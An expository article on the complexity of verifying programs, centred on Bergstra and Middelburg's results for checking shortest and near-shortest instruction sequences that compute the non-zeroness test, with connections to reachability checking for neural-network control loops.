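# How restricting programs changes the cost of checking them, and what follows for neural network controllers

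## Programs, controllers and the cost of checking them

Program verification aims to prove that a program does its job on every input, not only on those that somebody thought to test. No method can do this for arbitrary programs, and even for finite programs without loops, the general methods can take exponential time. Some restricted kinds of program take far less time to check. The same issue arises for neural networks that steer machines. *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (Schilling and Zimmermann, 2024) points out that engineers deploy such networks in safety-critical applications even though their workings are opaque.

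The *correctness problem* is to decide, given a program and a specified function, whether the program gives the specified output on every input. An input that produces a wrong output is a *counterexample*. Suppose a program should return the larger of two numbers but always returns the first. It is right on (7, 3), but the counterexample (3, 7) is enough to prove it incorrect.

The obvious way to decide whether a program is correct is to run it on every possible input. A program with n input bits has 2^n possible inputs, so 10 bits require 1,024 runs. 64 bits, the size of two 32-bit sensor readings, require about 1.8 × 10^19 runs, which would take about 585 years at a billion runs per second. Faster hardware hardly helps, because a machine a thousand times as fast could handle only about ten more input bits in the same time.

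In *On the Complexity of the Correctness Problem for Non-Zeroness Test Instruction Sequences*, Bergstra and Middelburg (2018) investigated when a checker can do better, and knew of no earlier work of this kind. They chose very simple programs called *instruction sequences*. In the form they used, an instruction sequence is a finite, loop-free list of instructions that read and set one-bit registers, jump forward or stop. These programs can still compute every function from n bits to one bit. They picked a similarly simple function, which tests whether any of the n bits is 1.

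### Degrees of difficulty

An algorithm runs in *polynomial time* if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size n, such as n^2. It runs in *exponential time* if the number of steps grows like 2^n. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* gives an example of each. Euclid's method for checking whether two numbers share a factor needs at most about five divisions per decimal digit. Trial division, which looks for the factors of one number, needs a number of steps proportional to the number itself, and a 60-digit binary number can exceed the age of the universe in seconds. Computer scientists call a problem *tractable* if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, and they write P for the class of tractable problems. These definitions use the worst input of each size, so a problem that is hard in the worst case may still be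 easy on most inputs that people meet in practice.

NP is the class of problems whose yes answers have short proofs that a computer can check in polynomial time. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) illustrates this with Sudoku, where finding a solution can be painstaking but checking a completed grid takes seconds. The standard example is *satisfiability*, or SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes a logical formula true. The formula "a and not b" is satisfiable (make a true and b false), while "a and not a" is not.

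For problems in co-NP, every "no" answer has a short proof. One example is deciding whether a formula is true under *every* choice of values, since a single choice that makes the formula false proves that the answer is "no".

To compare two problems, theorists look for a *reduction*, a fast translation that turns each instance of one problem into an instance of the other with the same answer. For example, a formula with n variables can be translated into an instruction sequence that reads n truth values, evaluates the formula and outputs the result. This program correctly computes the function that is 0 on every input exactly when nothing satisfies the formula. The translation is fast because the program need only be longer than the formula by a constant factor. A fast checker for instruction sequences would therefore also solve SAT quickly.

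A problem is *hard* for a class if every problem in the class reduces to it, and *complete* if it also belongs to the class. Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin independently proved in the early 1970s that SAT is NP-complete. Deciding whether a formula has no satisfying choice is therefore co-NP-complete, and by the reduction above, the correctness problem for instruction sequences in general is too. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete or co-NP-complete problem.

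Checking control loops involves two larger complexity classes. PSPACE contains the problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One such problem is whether a machine with n bits of memory in total, running in a loop from a fixed start, ever enters an error state. The machine has at most 2^n states, so it either reaches an error state within 2^n steps or starts to repeat itself. A simulation needs memory only for the n bits and a step counter, although it may take up to 2^n steps.

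NEXP resembles NP, except that the proof of a yes answer may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check. An example is the problem of deciding whether copies of a few patterned tiles can cover a square floor so that touching edges match, with the floor's side length given in binary. Thirty binary digits can specify a floor a billion tiles wide, and the natural proof is the layout of the whole floor.

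P lies inside NP, NP inside PSPACE, and PSPACE inside NEXP. For most of these pairs, no one has proved that the two classes differ. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also records a proof that NP is strictly smaller than NEXP, so no NEXP-complete problem has a polynomial-time algorithm. No one has found such an algorithm for an NP-complete or PSPACE-complete problem despite long effort, but no one has proved that none exists.

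Sometimes the time needed to solve a problem is exponential in only one feature of the input. A problem is *fixed-parameter tractable* if an algorithm solves it in time f(k) times a polynomial in the input size, where k is that feature. Suppose a museum has k guards to post at junctions, and every corridor needs a guard on at least one end. An algorithm can pick any unguarded corridor, try a guard at each end in turn, and repeat until the guards run out. This gives at most 2^k cases, each quick to work through. With ten guards, there are at most 1,024 cases, whether the museum has a hundred corridors or a million. Bergstra and Middelburg found that checking one restricted kind of program takes time of this form, with the exponential part depending on the *excess length* m, the number of instructions beyond those in the shortest correct program.

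### "Some input is bad" and "no input is bad"

A counterexample is a short proof that a program is wrong. Bergstra and Middelburg show this by simulating the program on the offending input and comparing its output with the specified one, which takes a number of steps proportional to the program's length. Nobody knows of a comparably short proof that works in general for showing that a program is right. Deciding whether a bad input exists is therefore an NP problem, and deciding whether all inputs are good is its complement, in co-NP.

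Bergstra and Middelburg ask whether a program is correct, and they show that this problem is co-NP-complete. Schilling and Zimmermann want to know whether a controller is safe, but they study the opposite question, whether the system can reach a bad state from some initial state. They cite a proof that this question is NP-complete for a network that runs only once. The two labels stand for the same degree of difficulty, because any algorithm that answers one form of a question also answers the opposite form if its yes and no answers are swapped.

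### The exponential time hypothesis

NP-completeness leaves open how slow the best algorithm has to be. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed a much sharper conjecture, the *exponential time hypothesis* (ETH). It concerns 3-SAT, the version of satisfiability in which each condition requires at least one of three variables or negated variables to be true. ETH states that, for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps on formulas with n variables. Many lower bounds depend on ETH. For example, if it is true, finding k people who all know each other in a group of n takes time n to a power that grows in proportion to k.

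ETH is false. OpenAI and Anthropic both published refutations in October 2026, with computer-checked proofs. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents an algorithm that also counts the satisfying assignments. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as a polynomial times 2^O(n log log n / √log n), where the exponent grows more slowly than n. A month later, Cook reported a simpler argument in *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026).

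Nothing has changed yet for anyone who runs a verifier. The computer scientist Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which includes any formula that fits in a computer's memory. The effect on theory is larger, because lower bounds derived from ETH have lost their premise, though they may still be true for other reasons. Completeness results never used ETH, so they still hold, and nobody had publicly settled whether P equals NP by late November 2026. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, had lowered his confidence that P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% after the refutation, then raised it to 96% when the same two companies proved an algebraic analogue of the conjecture.

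### Programs that may never stop

All the problems above are *decidable*, meaning that some algorithm always reaches the right answer, if slowly. The *halting problem* is to decide whether a given program ever stops on a given input. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that this problem is undecidable, so no program can solve it in every case. If one could, a programmer could use it to build a program D that takes the text of any program and checks whether that program stops when run on its own text. D would then run forever if the program stops, and stop if it doesn't. This leads to a contradiction when D is run on its own text, because D would stop exactly if it did not stop.

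*Rice's theorem*, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 dissertation, extends this to every property of what a program computes, except properties that all programs have or none has. For example, a checker that could decide whether any program squares numbers could also solve the halting problem. To find out whether program A halts on input i, we could write a new program that runs A on i, discards the result, and then squares its own input. The new program squares numbers exactly when A halts on i. Computing a specified function is also a property of what a program computes, so the correctness problem is undecidable for programs in general. The theorem does not apply to properties of a program's text, such as whether it contains a backward jump. A checker can therefore reject programs that lack a restricted form, and correctness may be easier to decide for the rest.

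Both proofs rely on programs that may run forever, and an instruction sequence cannot. It only jumps forward, so it executes each instruction at most once, and a list of 100 instructions has either stopped or got stuck after at most 100 steps. Halting is therefore easy to decide, and correctness can be decided by running the sequence on every input. According to Bergstra and Middelburg, this takes on the order of (n + m) · 2^n steps for their function, where m is again the excess length. Checking correctness is thus possible, but the number of steps may still make it infeasible in practice.

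### Networks and control loops

A *ReLU network* is a neural network whose units output max(0, z), where z is a weighted sum of their inputs plus a constant. (ReLU stands for rectified linear unit.) The final output is usually a plain weighted sum. Here is a network with two such neurons, which turns the speed x of a small vehicle into a braking command y:

- h₁ = max(0, 2x − 1)
- h₂ = max(0, x − 2)
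- y = h₁ − 2h₂

At speed 1 the first neuron gives 1 and the second gives 0, so the command is 1. At speed 5 the neurons give 9 and 3, and the command is 9 − 6 = 3. The command is 0 up to speed 0.5, rises in a straight line to 3 at speed 2, and stays at 3 after that.

It is impossible to run this network on every input, since x can be any real number. But each neuron is either off (output 0) or on, and for any fixed on/off pattern the network is a linear formula. Two neurons allow four patterns, of which three occur here, and checking those three proves that the command stays within the range from 0 to 3 at every speed. With k neurons there can be up to 2^k patterns, so the number of cases to check can again grow exponentially, this time with the number of neurons.

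A *controller* reads the state of a physical system, called the *plant*, and computes a command for it. The two form a *closed loop* when each one's output feeds into the other. In Schilling and Zimmermann's definition, the network N computes the command u from the current state x, the plant P computes the next state from x and u, and the process repeats. Suppose the plant in the braking example lowers the speed by half the command at each step. From speed 5 the vehicle slows to 3.5, then 2, then 0.5, where the command is 0, so it stays at that speed and never comes to rest. Every command was within its proper range, so a check of the network alone would have missed the fault.

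### Three meanings of "bounded"

Whether a bound on a real controller makes checking it a finite job depends on what is bounded, which may be the network, the precision of its numbers or how long it runs.

A bound on the network makes checking decidable if the network runs once, since there are then finitely many on/off patterns to go through, but not if it runs in a loop without a time limit. Schilling and Zimmermann proved that the reachability problem is undecidable even for networks with three inputs, three outputs and six hidden layers, and with a plant that only returns the network's output as the next state. This is because the numbers can grow without limit as the loop runs and so serve as unlimited memory.

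Fixed precision removes that memory. If the state consists of d numbers of b bits each, and the model of the plant rounds its numbers in the same way, the whole system has at most 2^(db) states and must eventually repeat a state. The question therefore becomes decidable, much like the question about the machine with n bits of memory. Deciding it can still take a lot of computation, because two 32-bit numbers already give 2^64 states.

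A bounded *horizon* limits the number of control steps over which the property must hold. With a horizon of T steps and a plant as simple as the one in the braking example, an engineer can chain T copies of the controller and plant into one large network that runs once. That keeps the problem decidable even with exact real numbers, but the number of possible patterns grows exponentially with T. Four steps of the braking example involve eight neurons and up to 256 patterns, and a proof for those four steps does not cover the fifth.

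## Checking the shortest programs for one simple task

For one simple function, a checker can decide whether a program of the shortest possible length is correct without running it. Bergstra and Middelburg proved this for their instruction sequences by first working out how short a correct program can be, and then what every correct program of that length looks like.

### Registers and instructions

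A program has n *input registers* (in1, in2 and so on), one *output register* (out), and as many *auxiliary registers* as it needs for intermediate results. The input registers start with the input bits, and all other registers start at 0. The input registers are read-only, the output register is write-only, and the program can both read and write the auxiliary registers.

Besides instructions that set a register to 0 or 1, there are four kinds that matter here:

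- A *positive test*, written +in1, reads in1. If the register contains 1, execution continues with the next instruction. If it contains 0, execution skips the next instruction.
- A *negative test*, written −in1, does the reverse. It skips the next instruction if the register contains 1.
- A *forward jump*, such as "jump 3", moves execution to the third instruction after it.
- *Stop* ends the run, and the bit in out is then the answer.

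A program that jumps past its last instruction never reaches a stop, so it gives no answer and counts as incorrect.

*Instruction Sequence Based Non-uniform Complexity Classes* (Bergstra and Middelburg, 2014) proves that these few instructions can compute every function from n bits to one bit, even without auxiliary registers. *Quantitative Expressiveness of Instruction Sequence Classes for Computation on Single Bit Registers* (Bergstra, 2019) gives a short proof that adds one input at a time. A function with no inputs is a constant, which two instructions compute by setting out to that constant and then stopping. A function of n + 1 bits splits into two functions of n bits, one for when the last bit is 0 and one for when it is 1. If we have a program for each, we can combine them by writing a positive test of the last input register, then a jump, the program for 0 and the program for 1.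 If the last bit is 1, the jump skips the program for 0 and the program for 1 runs. If the last bit is 0, the test skips the jump and the program for 0 runs.

Each new input doubles the program's length and adds two instructions, so a program for n inputs has 2^(n+2) − 2 instructions. That is 62 for four inputs and about 7.4 × 10^19 for 64. There are 2^(2^n) functions of n bits but far fewer short programs, so some functions need long ones. Bergstra and Middelburg used this to calculate that for every n above 11, some function needs more than 2^n/n instructions.

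### The non-zeroness test

The function that Bergstra and Middelburg studied, the *non-zeroness test*, needs very few instructions. It outputs 1 if at least one input bit is 1, and 0 otherwise. If the input bits are read as a binary number, the function tests whether that number is nonzero. Logicians and circuit designers call this function OR.

The obvious program goes through the registers one by one. For each register it has a positive test followed by "set out to 1", and at the end it has a stop. Its length is 2n + 1, or nine instructions for four inputs. But seven are enough:

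1. −in1
2. +in2
3. set out to 1
4. −in3
5. +in4
6. set out to 1
7. stop

On input 0000, instruction 1 finds a 0 and passes execution to instruction 2, which also finds a 0, so execution skips instruction 3. Instructions 4 and 5 also find 0s, so execution skips instruction 6 and the program stops with `out` still at 0.

On input 0100, instruction 1 reads a 0 and instruction 2 reads a 1, so execution reaches instruction 3, which sets `out` to 1. The remaining tests read only zeros, and the program stops with the answer 1.

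On input 1000, instruction 1, a negative test, reads a 1, so execution skips instruction 2 and continues at instruction 3, which sets `out` to 1. The rest of the run is the same as for 0100.

The program is shorter because two registers share one "set out to 1" instruction, whereas the obvious program has one for each register. If in1 is 1, execution skips the test of in2 and goes straight to the shared instruction. If in1 is 0, the test of in2 determines whether that instruction runs. A test can skip only one instruction, so a third register cannot share it in the same way.

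If n is even, each pair of registers takes three instructions and the stop takes one, for a total of 3n/2 + 1. If n is odd, the leftover register takes two more instructions, a positive test and a "set out to 1", for a total of 3(n + 1)/2.

| Inputs | Obvious program | Paired program |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 5 | 4 |
| 3 | 7 | 6 |
| 4 | 9 | 7 |
| 5 | 11 | 9 |
| 6 | 13 | 10 |
| 64 | 129 | 97 |

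### Why nothing shorter works

Bergstra and Middelburg proved that no correct program for the non-zeroness test is shorter than the paired one, whatever instructions it uses. Their main tool is *register elimination*, which turns a program for some number of inputs into one for fewer inputs.

Suppose in3 always contains 0. A positive test of in3 then always skips the next instruction, so we can replace the test with "jump 2". A negative test always continues with the next instruction, so we can replace it with "jump 1". The new program no longer reads in3. If the old program correctly checked whether any of n + 1 bits was 1, the new one does the same for the other n, because an extra 0 never changes the answer.

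The proof is by induction on the number of inputs. With one input, a correct program must read the input register, set the output register and stop, so it needs at least three instructions. For more inputs, the proof shows that a correct program shorter than the claimed minimum would imply another that is shorter than the minimum for fewer inputs, which earlier steps have ruled out.

Take four inputs, and suppose somebody offers a correct program with six instructions. We may assume that it starts with a test of an input register, because any other first instruction would be useless or replaceable. A jump at the start, for example, could go, along with everything it jumps over. (An opening "set out to 1" needs more care, and the authors deal with it by proving a slightly stronger theorem that also covers programs whose output register starts at 1.) There are then three main cases:

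- The program starts with a positive test, say +in1. Fix in1 at 0. Execution now always skips the second instruction, so the first two can go. That leaves a four-instruction program for three inputs, but three inputs need six.
- The program starts with −in1 and then +in2. Fix both registers at 0. Execution always goes from the first instruction to the second and then skips the third, so all three can go. That leaves a three-instruction program for two inputs, but two inputs need four.
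- The program starts with −in1 and then −in2. Fix only in2 at 0. If in1 contains 1, execution skips the second instruction and reaches the third. If in1 contains 0, execution passes through the second instruction and reaches the third anyway. The first two instructions therefore have no effect and can go, which again leaves four instructions for three inputs.

If the second instruction is anything else, a simplification removes it and leads to the same kind of contradiction. The argument works for every n because removing one input lowers the minimum by at most two, and removing two inputs lowers it by exactly three.

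Bergstra and Middelburg point out that register elimination resembles *gate elimination*, a method for proving that a Boolean circuit needs at least a certain number of gates. A Boolean circuit is a loop-free network of logic gates such as AND, OR and NOT. *Convergent Gate Elimination and Constructive Circuit Lower Bounds* (Carmosino, Dang and Jackman, 2026) illustrates the method with a classical proof by Schnorr about the *parity* function, also called XOR. Parity outputs 1 if the number of 1s in the input is odd. Fixing one of the n inputs of a parity circuit at a constant makes at least three gates redundant, and the simplified circuit computes parity, or its opposite, for the other n − 1 inputs. By induction, every parity circuit has at least 3(n − 1) gates, not counting NOT gates.

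A lower bound of this kind lets a checker reject some programs by counting their instructions. For example, any program with fewer than seven instructions fails the non-zeroness test for four inputs. For parity circuits, Carmosino and colleagues turned Schnorr's proof into an efficient algorithm that takes any circuit with fewer than 3(n − 1) gates and finds an input on which the circuit computes the wrong parity.

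### All the shortest programs

The paired program is one of many correct programs of minimum length, and a checker has to accept all of them. Bergstra and Middelburg found that these programs are all variations on the same pattern.

The program may read the input registers in any order. If n is odd, the leftover register with its own "set out to 1" may come at the start, at the end or between any two pairs.

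Any "set out to 1" except the last can be replaced with a jump that leads to a later one. In the program above, replacing instruction 3 with "jump 3" would send execution straight to instruction 6. The new program is the same length but often runs faster, because it stops testing registers once it has found a 1. On input 1000, it executes four instructions instead of five.

In the full model, an instruction that sets a register can also act as a test, and the value it writes is the test's result. "Set out to 1" always writes a 1, so turning it into a positive test changes nothing, but turning it into a negative test makes it skip the next instruction. This does no harm in the middle of the program, where out already contains the right answer, but the last "Set out to 1" would skip the stop.

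For odd n there is one more variation, in which the program reads one register twice. Here is an example for three inputs:

1. −in1
2. +in2
3. +in3
4. +in3
5. set out to 1
6. stop

Execution reaches instruction 3 only if in1 or in2 contains 1, so the answer must be 1 by then. If in3 contains 0, execution skips instruction 4 and reaches instruction 5. If in3 contains 1, execution passes both tests and also reaches instruction 5. When in1 and in2 both contain 0, execution skips instruction 3, and instruction 4 tests in3.

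Bergstra and Middelburg had to prove that every program in this family is correct and that every correct program of minimum length belongs to it. Proving the second claim took another long induction with register elimination. A program of minimum length has no instructions to spare, so fixing one or two registers at 0 and removing the unneeded instructions leaves a shortest program for fewer inputs. The form of that smaller program is already known from the induction, so only a few possibilities are left for the instructions at the front of the original.

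### A check that runs no inputs

With this description, checking a program of minimum length becomes a matter of recognising a pattern. Bergstra and Middelburg describe a checker that does the following:

1. It scans the program once to see whether tests, output instructions, jumps and the final stop occur in the right arrangement. This takes a number of steps proportional to n.
2. It makes sure that the program reads every input register exactly once. A straightforward comparison takes on the order of n² steps.
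3. It follows every jump, through further jumps if necessary, to make sure that it ends at an instruction that sets out to 1. This also takes on the order of n² steps.

If the program fails these checks, the checker looks for the exceptional form, in which one register is read twice. This also takes O(n²) steps, meaning at most a constant times n² for large n, so the total is O(n²). This bound is for a random access machine, an idealised computer on which each basic operation on an integer takes one step. On a Turing machine, a more primitive model, the bound could rise to the order of n^6, which is still polynomial.

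For 64 inputs, n² is only 4,096. If the last pair in the 97-instruction paired program for 64 inputs mistakenly reads in63 twice and never reads in64, the program still gives the right answer on every input except the one in which in64 contains the only 1. Random testing would almost certainly miss that input, but the checker rejects the program because in64 is missing.

The checker can be this quick because Bergstra and Middelburg had already proved that every program in the family is correct and that no other program of this length is. Without the second result, a program that didn't match the pattern might still be correct, so the checker couldn't reject it. That result applies only at the minimum length. A longer program can be correct without fitting the pattern, and checking longer programs is much harder in general.

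### Parity and the need for memory

None of the shortest programs for the non-zeroness test uses an auxiliary register. Bergstra and Middelburg derive this from their description of the family. A program for this function has little to store, because the answer can no longer change once the program finds a 1.

Parity is different, because each additional 1 in the input reverses the answer. In *Instruction Sequence Size Complexity of Parity*, Bergstra and Middelburg (2014) compared programs for parity with and without auxiliary registers, after adding an instruction that flips the bit in an auxiliary register. With that instruction, a program can test each input register and flip the auxiliary register whenever it finds a 1, so the auxiliary register holds the parity of the bits read so far. The program then copies that bit to the output. This takes 2n + 3 instructions.

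Without auxiliary registers, a program has to keep track of the parity by its position in the instruction list. One such program contains two tests for every input register after the first. Execution reaches the positive test if the number of 1s so far is even, and the negative test if it is odd. With the jumps needed to keep the two routes apart, this takes 5n − 2 instructions. For two or more inputs, every program without auxiliary registers provably needs more than 2n + 3 instructions. The proof for two inputs excludes every program of seven instructions, on the order of ten million candidates, through a long series of case distinctions made by hand.

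The extra instruction matters to this result, because Bergstra and Middelburg (2015) report in *On Instruction Sets for Boolean Registers in Program Algebra* that they could not prove the lower bound with the original instruction set. They also showed that at most four of the original instructions can replace any missing one, so the choice of instruction set changes program lengths by at most a factor of four. That factor is small for most purposes, but it is larger than the ratio of 5n − 2 to 2n + 3. They conjectured that auxiliary registers also shorten parity programs under the original instruction set. For the non-zeroness test, the choice makes no difference, since the shortest programs use no auxiliary registers even when the flip instruction is available.

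The simple structure of the shortest non-zeroness programs is therefore partly due to the function, not only to the kind of program. Results on circuits support this. Carmosino, Dang and Jackman (2025) note in *Simple Circuit Extensions for XOR in PTIME* that the smallest circuits for OR are *read-once*, meaning that they use each input exactly once. The shortest instruction sequences for the same function are also read-once, apart from the exception for odd n. In the smallest parity circuits, by contrast, each input feeds two gates.

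The smallest parity circuits have a recognisable form. Carmosino and colleagues proved that each one is a tree of n − 1 blocks, and that each block computes the parity of two bits or its opposite. Their proof relied repeatedly on knowing that the minimum is exactly 3(n − 1) gates. They list circuit lower bounds for six kinds of function, and parity is the only one whose exact minimum is known. The minimum length of an instruction sequence for even parity is not known. Bergstra listed it as an open problem in 2019, both with and without an auxiliary register. Without that number, nobody can say which parity programs are the shortest or describe the pattern that a checker should look for.

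## What happens when programs may be slightly longer

The pattern that makes the shortest programs easy to check no longer holds once a program can be even one instruction longer. With 98 instructions instead of 97, a correct program for 64 inputs can have a separate "set out to 1" for each of two paired registers. It can also start with a useless "set out to 0", or write to an auxiliary register that it never reads. Bergstra and Middelburg have no description of all correct programs at these lengths, so a checker has nothing to compare a candidate with. How hard checking becomes depends on the excess length m and on which instructions the program may use.

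### Trying every input

Running the program on every input takes O((n + m) · 2^n) steps, which is exponential in n but only linear in m. For 64 inputs, raising the excess from 1 to 97 roughly doubles the work.

Bergstra and Middelburg give no better bound than this for programs that may use every kind of instruction, even when m = 1. One extra instruction therefore raises the bound for 64 inputs from the order of 4,096 steps to the order of 10^21. This increase is in the bound they could prove, and nobody has shown that checking programs with one extra instruction is actually hard.

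### A formula inside the program

Bergstra and Middelburg prove that the correctness problem is co-NP-complete when the excess may grow in proportion to n. The result holds for any fixed fraction q above 0, however small, with an excess of up to qn plus a small constant.

The proof turns a logical formula P into a program that is correct exactly when nothing satisfies P. The program has three parts:

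1. It computes the non-zeroness test but stores the result in an auxiliary register, aux1.
2. It evaluates P, using the input registers as the variables.
3. If P is false, it outputs the bit in aux1. If P is true, it outputs the opposite.

Such a program gives the wrong answer on the inputs that satisfy P and on no others.

For the second part, Bergstra and Middelburg had already described a translation in 2014. It turns each formula into a block of instructions. If the formula is true, execution continues with the first instruction after the block, and if it is false, execution skips that instruction. A single positive test already behaves like this, so it can serve as the block for a variable. Larger formulas are built up as follows:

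- "Not A" is the block for A, then "jump 2".
- "A or B" is the block for A, then a jump to the first instruction after the block for B, then the block for B.
- "A and B" is the block for A, then "jump 2", then a jump to the second instruction after the block for B, then the block for B.

Each variable, "not" and "or" takes one instruction and each "and" takes two, so the translation is never much longer than the formula.

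Here is the complete program for two inputs and the formula "in1 and not in2":

1. −in1
2. +in2
3. set aux1 to 1
4. +in1
5. jump 2
6. jump 4
7. +in2
8. jump 2
9. jump 4
10. +aux1
11. set out to 1
12. stop
13. +aux1
14. set out to 0, then skip the next instruction
15. set out to 1
16. stop

Instructions 1 to 3 are the test, 4 to 8 are the formula, and the rest produce the answer. Instruction 14 is a positive test that writes a 0, so it always skips the next instruction. On input 01, the test sets aux1 to 1. Instruction 4 then finds a 0, and execution goes through instruction 6 to instruction 10, which gives the correct answer 1. On input 10, the formula is true, and execution goes from instruction 4 through 5, 7 and 9 to 13. Since aux1 contains 1, instruction 14 sets out to 0 and the program stops with the wrong answer. The other two inputs give correct answers, so 10 is the only counterexample.

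Replacing instruction 7 with +in1 changes the formula to "in1 and not in1". No input satisfies this formula, so execution never reaches instruction 13 and the program is correct. For a long formula, deciding whether such a program is correct is as hard as deciding whether the formula is satisfiable.

The original's introductory description of the third part mistakenly states that the program negates the result when the formula is *false*. The instructions negate it when the formula is true, as the conclusion of the proof requires.

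The 16-instruction program has an excess of 12, which is far above the allowance qn when q is small and there are only two inputs. Adding input registers that the formula never mentions solves this. Every two added registers lengthen both the program and the minimum by three instructions, so the excess stays at 12 while the allowance grows. If q is 1/10, 120 registers in total are enough, because the minimum is then 181 instructions and the program has 193.

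The extra registers do not affect whether the program is correct. If some values of in1 and in2 satisfy the formula, the program is wrong for those values no matter what the other 118 registers contain. The number of registers is proportional to the length of the formula, so the translation remains fast.

Checking is hard for the class as a whole, but many programs in it are easy to check. For example, Bergstra and Middelburg point out that the obvious program, with one "set out to 1" per register, belongs to the class for a suitable q. Its excess is about n/2, and it is clearly correct.

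### Programs that only read and jump

The hard programs above evaluate a formula on registers they have already read. Bergstra and Middelburg obtained a faster check for a restricted class of programs by looking at how often a program reads each register.

A *good instruction sequence* contains only tests of input registers and forward jumps, followed by one "set out to 1" and a stop. Its answer is 1 exactly when the run reaches the second-to-last instruction. The paired program for four inputs takes this form if a jump replaces its first "set out to 1":

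1. −in1
2. +in2
3. jump 3
4. −in3
5. +in4
6. set out to 1
7. stop

This program is also read-once, and Bergstra and Middelburg call such sequences *very good*. For a read-once sequence, one pass from the last instruction to the first can establish whether the answer is 1 on every input. The pass marks each instruction from which the answer is certain to be 1:

- It marks "set out to 1" but not the stop.
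- It marks a jump if the jump's target is marked.
- It marks a test if both instructions to which the test can lead are marked.

The answer is 1 on every input if the first instruction ends up marked. The number of steps is proportional to the length of the program.

To check that the program above always answers 1 when in2 contains 1, we first replace instruction 2 with "jump 1", because a positive test behaves that way on a 1. The pass then marks instruction 6 but not 7. It leaves 5 unmarked because that test can lead to the stop, and 4 unmarked because that test can lead to 5. It then marks 3 because it jumps to 6, 2 because it leads to 3, and 1 because it leads to either 2 or 3, which are both marked. These seven simple steps cover all eight inputs in which in2 contains 1.

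A complete check of a read-once good sequence needs one ordinary run and n such passes. The run checks that the answer is 0 when all inputs are 0. Each pass fixes one register at 1 and checks that the answer is then always 1. Every nonzero input contains a 1, so the run and the passes together cover every input. The total is O(n(n + m)), with no exponential term at any length. For 64 inputs and a program of 194 instructions, twice the minimum, the passes process a total of about 12,400 instructions.

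The method fails if a program reads a register twice. An example is the exceptional shortest program for three inputs: −in1, +in2, +in3, +in3, "set out to 1", stop. If in1 contains 1, the answer is always 1. But the pass leaves the second test of in3 unmarked, because a 0 there would lead to the stop, and therefore leaves the first test unmarked too. The pass treats the two tests as independent, although when in1 contains 1, a real run reaches the second test only if in3 contains 1.

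Bergstra and Middelburg solve this by trying every setting of the repeated registers. Their algorithm has three steps:

1. Find the registers that the program reads more than once. If there are 6m or more, reject the program, because a correct one always has fewer.
2. Fix all the repeated registers at 0, which leaves a read-once program for the other registers. Check that it computes the non-zeroness test for those.
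3. Go through every other setting of the repeated registers. Each contains a 1, so the answer must be 1 whatever the remaining registers contain. One backward pass per setting checks this.

There are fewer than 2^(6m) settings, so the algorithm takes O(2^(6m) · (n + m) + n(n + m)) steps. This is polynomial in n for any fixed m, and the problem is fixed-parameter tractable in m. The number of unstable neurons is a similar parameter in checking a neural network.

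### Why so few registers can repeat

Counting instructions gives the bound in the first step. The following argument, which is not in the paper, gives a slightly better bound.

The *zero route* of a correct good sequence is its run on the all-zero input. If exactly one register contains a 1, some test of that register must permanently divert the run from the zero route, or the answer would be 0. This test is the register's *decisive test*, and the instruction it diverts the run to is an *exit*. A positive test diverts the run to the next instruction and a negative test to the one after that, so at most two decisive tests can share an exit.

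For even n, a correct program therefore needs n decisive tests, at least n/2 exits and a stop. One of the exits can be the final "set out to 1". The minimum length is thus 3n/2 + 1 instructions.

A second read of a register can only be an exit, where it replaces a jump, or a *spare* instruction that is none of these. Each spare instruction adds 1 to the excess. A test can serve as an exit only if there is an unshared exit two places after it or a spare instruction right next to it. Using two unshared exits in place of one shared exit also adds 1 to the excess. A spare instruction can have such a test on each side and can itself be a second read, so it accounts for at most three repeated registers. These limits allow at most 3m repeated registers for even n, and a similar count gives at most 3m + 1 for odd n.

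Bergstra and Middelburg derive their bound of 6m from a lemma that is false as worded. According to the lemma, a correct read-once good sequence with k short jumps ("jump 1" or "jump 2") can be made at least k − 1 instructions shorter. One counterexample is the program for five inputs that has a positive test and a "jump 2" for each of the first four registers, followed by +in5, "set out to 1" and a stop. It is correct because each jump leads to the next one and the last leads to "set out to 1". It has 11 instructions and four short jumps, so by the lemma a correct program of at most eight instructions should exist, but the minimum for five inputs is nine. The theorem still holds, because the count above does not use the lemma.

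The number of settings to try grows quickly with m under either bound:

| Excess m | Settings if fewer than 6m registers repeat, 2^(6m) | Settings if at most 3m + 1 repeat, 2^(3m+1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 16 |
| 5 | about 1.1 billion | 65,536 |
| 10 | about 1.2 × 10^18 | about 2.1 billion |

At a billion steps per second, the first bound is about two minutes for a program with 64 inputs and an excess of 5. With an excess of 10, it is several thousand years, which is little better than running the program on every input. These times are worst cases, because the algorithm tries only the settings of registers that the program repeats. If a program with an excess of 10 repeats five registers, the algorithm has 32 settings to try.

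### How much excess is too much

Bergstra and Middelburg found that if the excess may grow in proportion to n, the problem is co-NP-complete again, even when programs are restricted to good sequences. A good sequence has no auxiliary register to store the result of the first part, but the run's position in the instruction list can record it instead, as in the parity programs without auxiliary registers. The program contains two copies of the formula, and a run goes through one if it has found a 1 and through the other if it has not. Either way, it reads the formula's variables a second time.

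With linear excess, good sequences are hard to check in general, but read-once good sequences remain easy to check at any length. The difference is due to repeated reads. The reduction has to evaluate its formula on inputs that it has already tested, and a program that reads a register only once cannot make a later test depend on the same bit.

The hardness result extends to much smaller excesses. Bergstra and Middelburg do not state this, but it follows from their reduction, because the formula alone determines the excess and the number of unused registers can be chosen freely. If the excess may be at most √n, for example, a formula with 100 variables and connectives leads to an excess of at most 156, so 24,336 input registers are enough. For a limit of n^e, with any fixed e above 0, the number of registers needed is the excess raised to the power 1/e. This is still polynomial in the length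 of the formula, so the problem is co-NP-complete for every such e. The same argument works for good sequences, where the second copy of the formula roughly doubles the excess.

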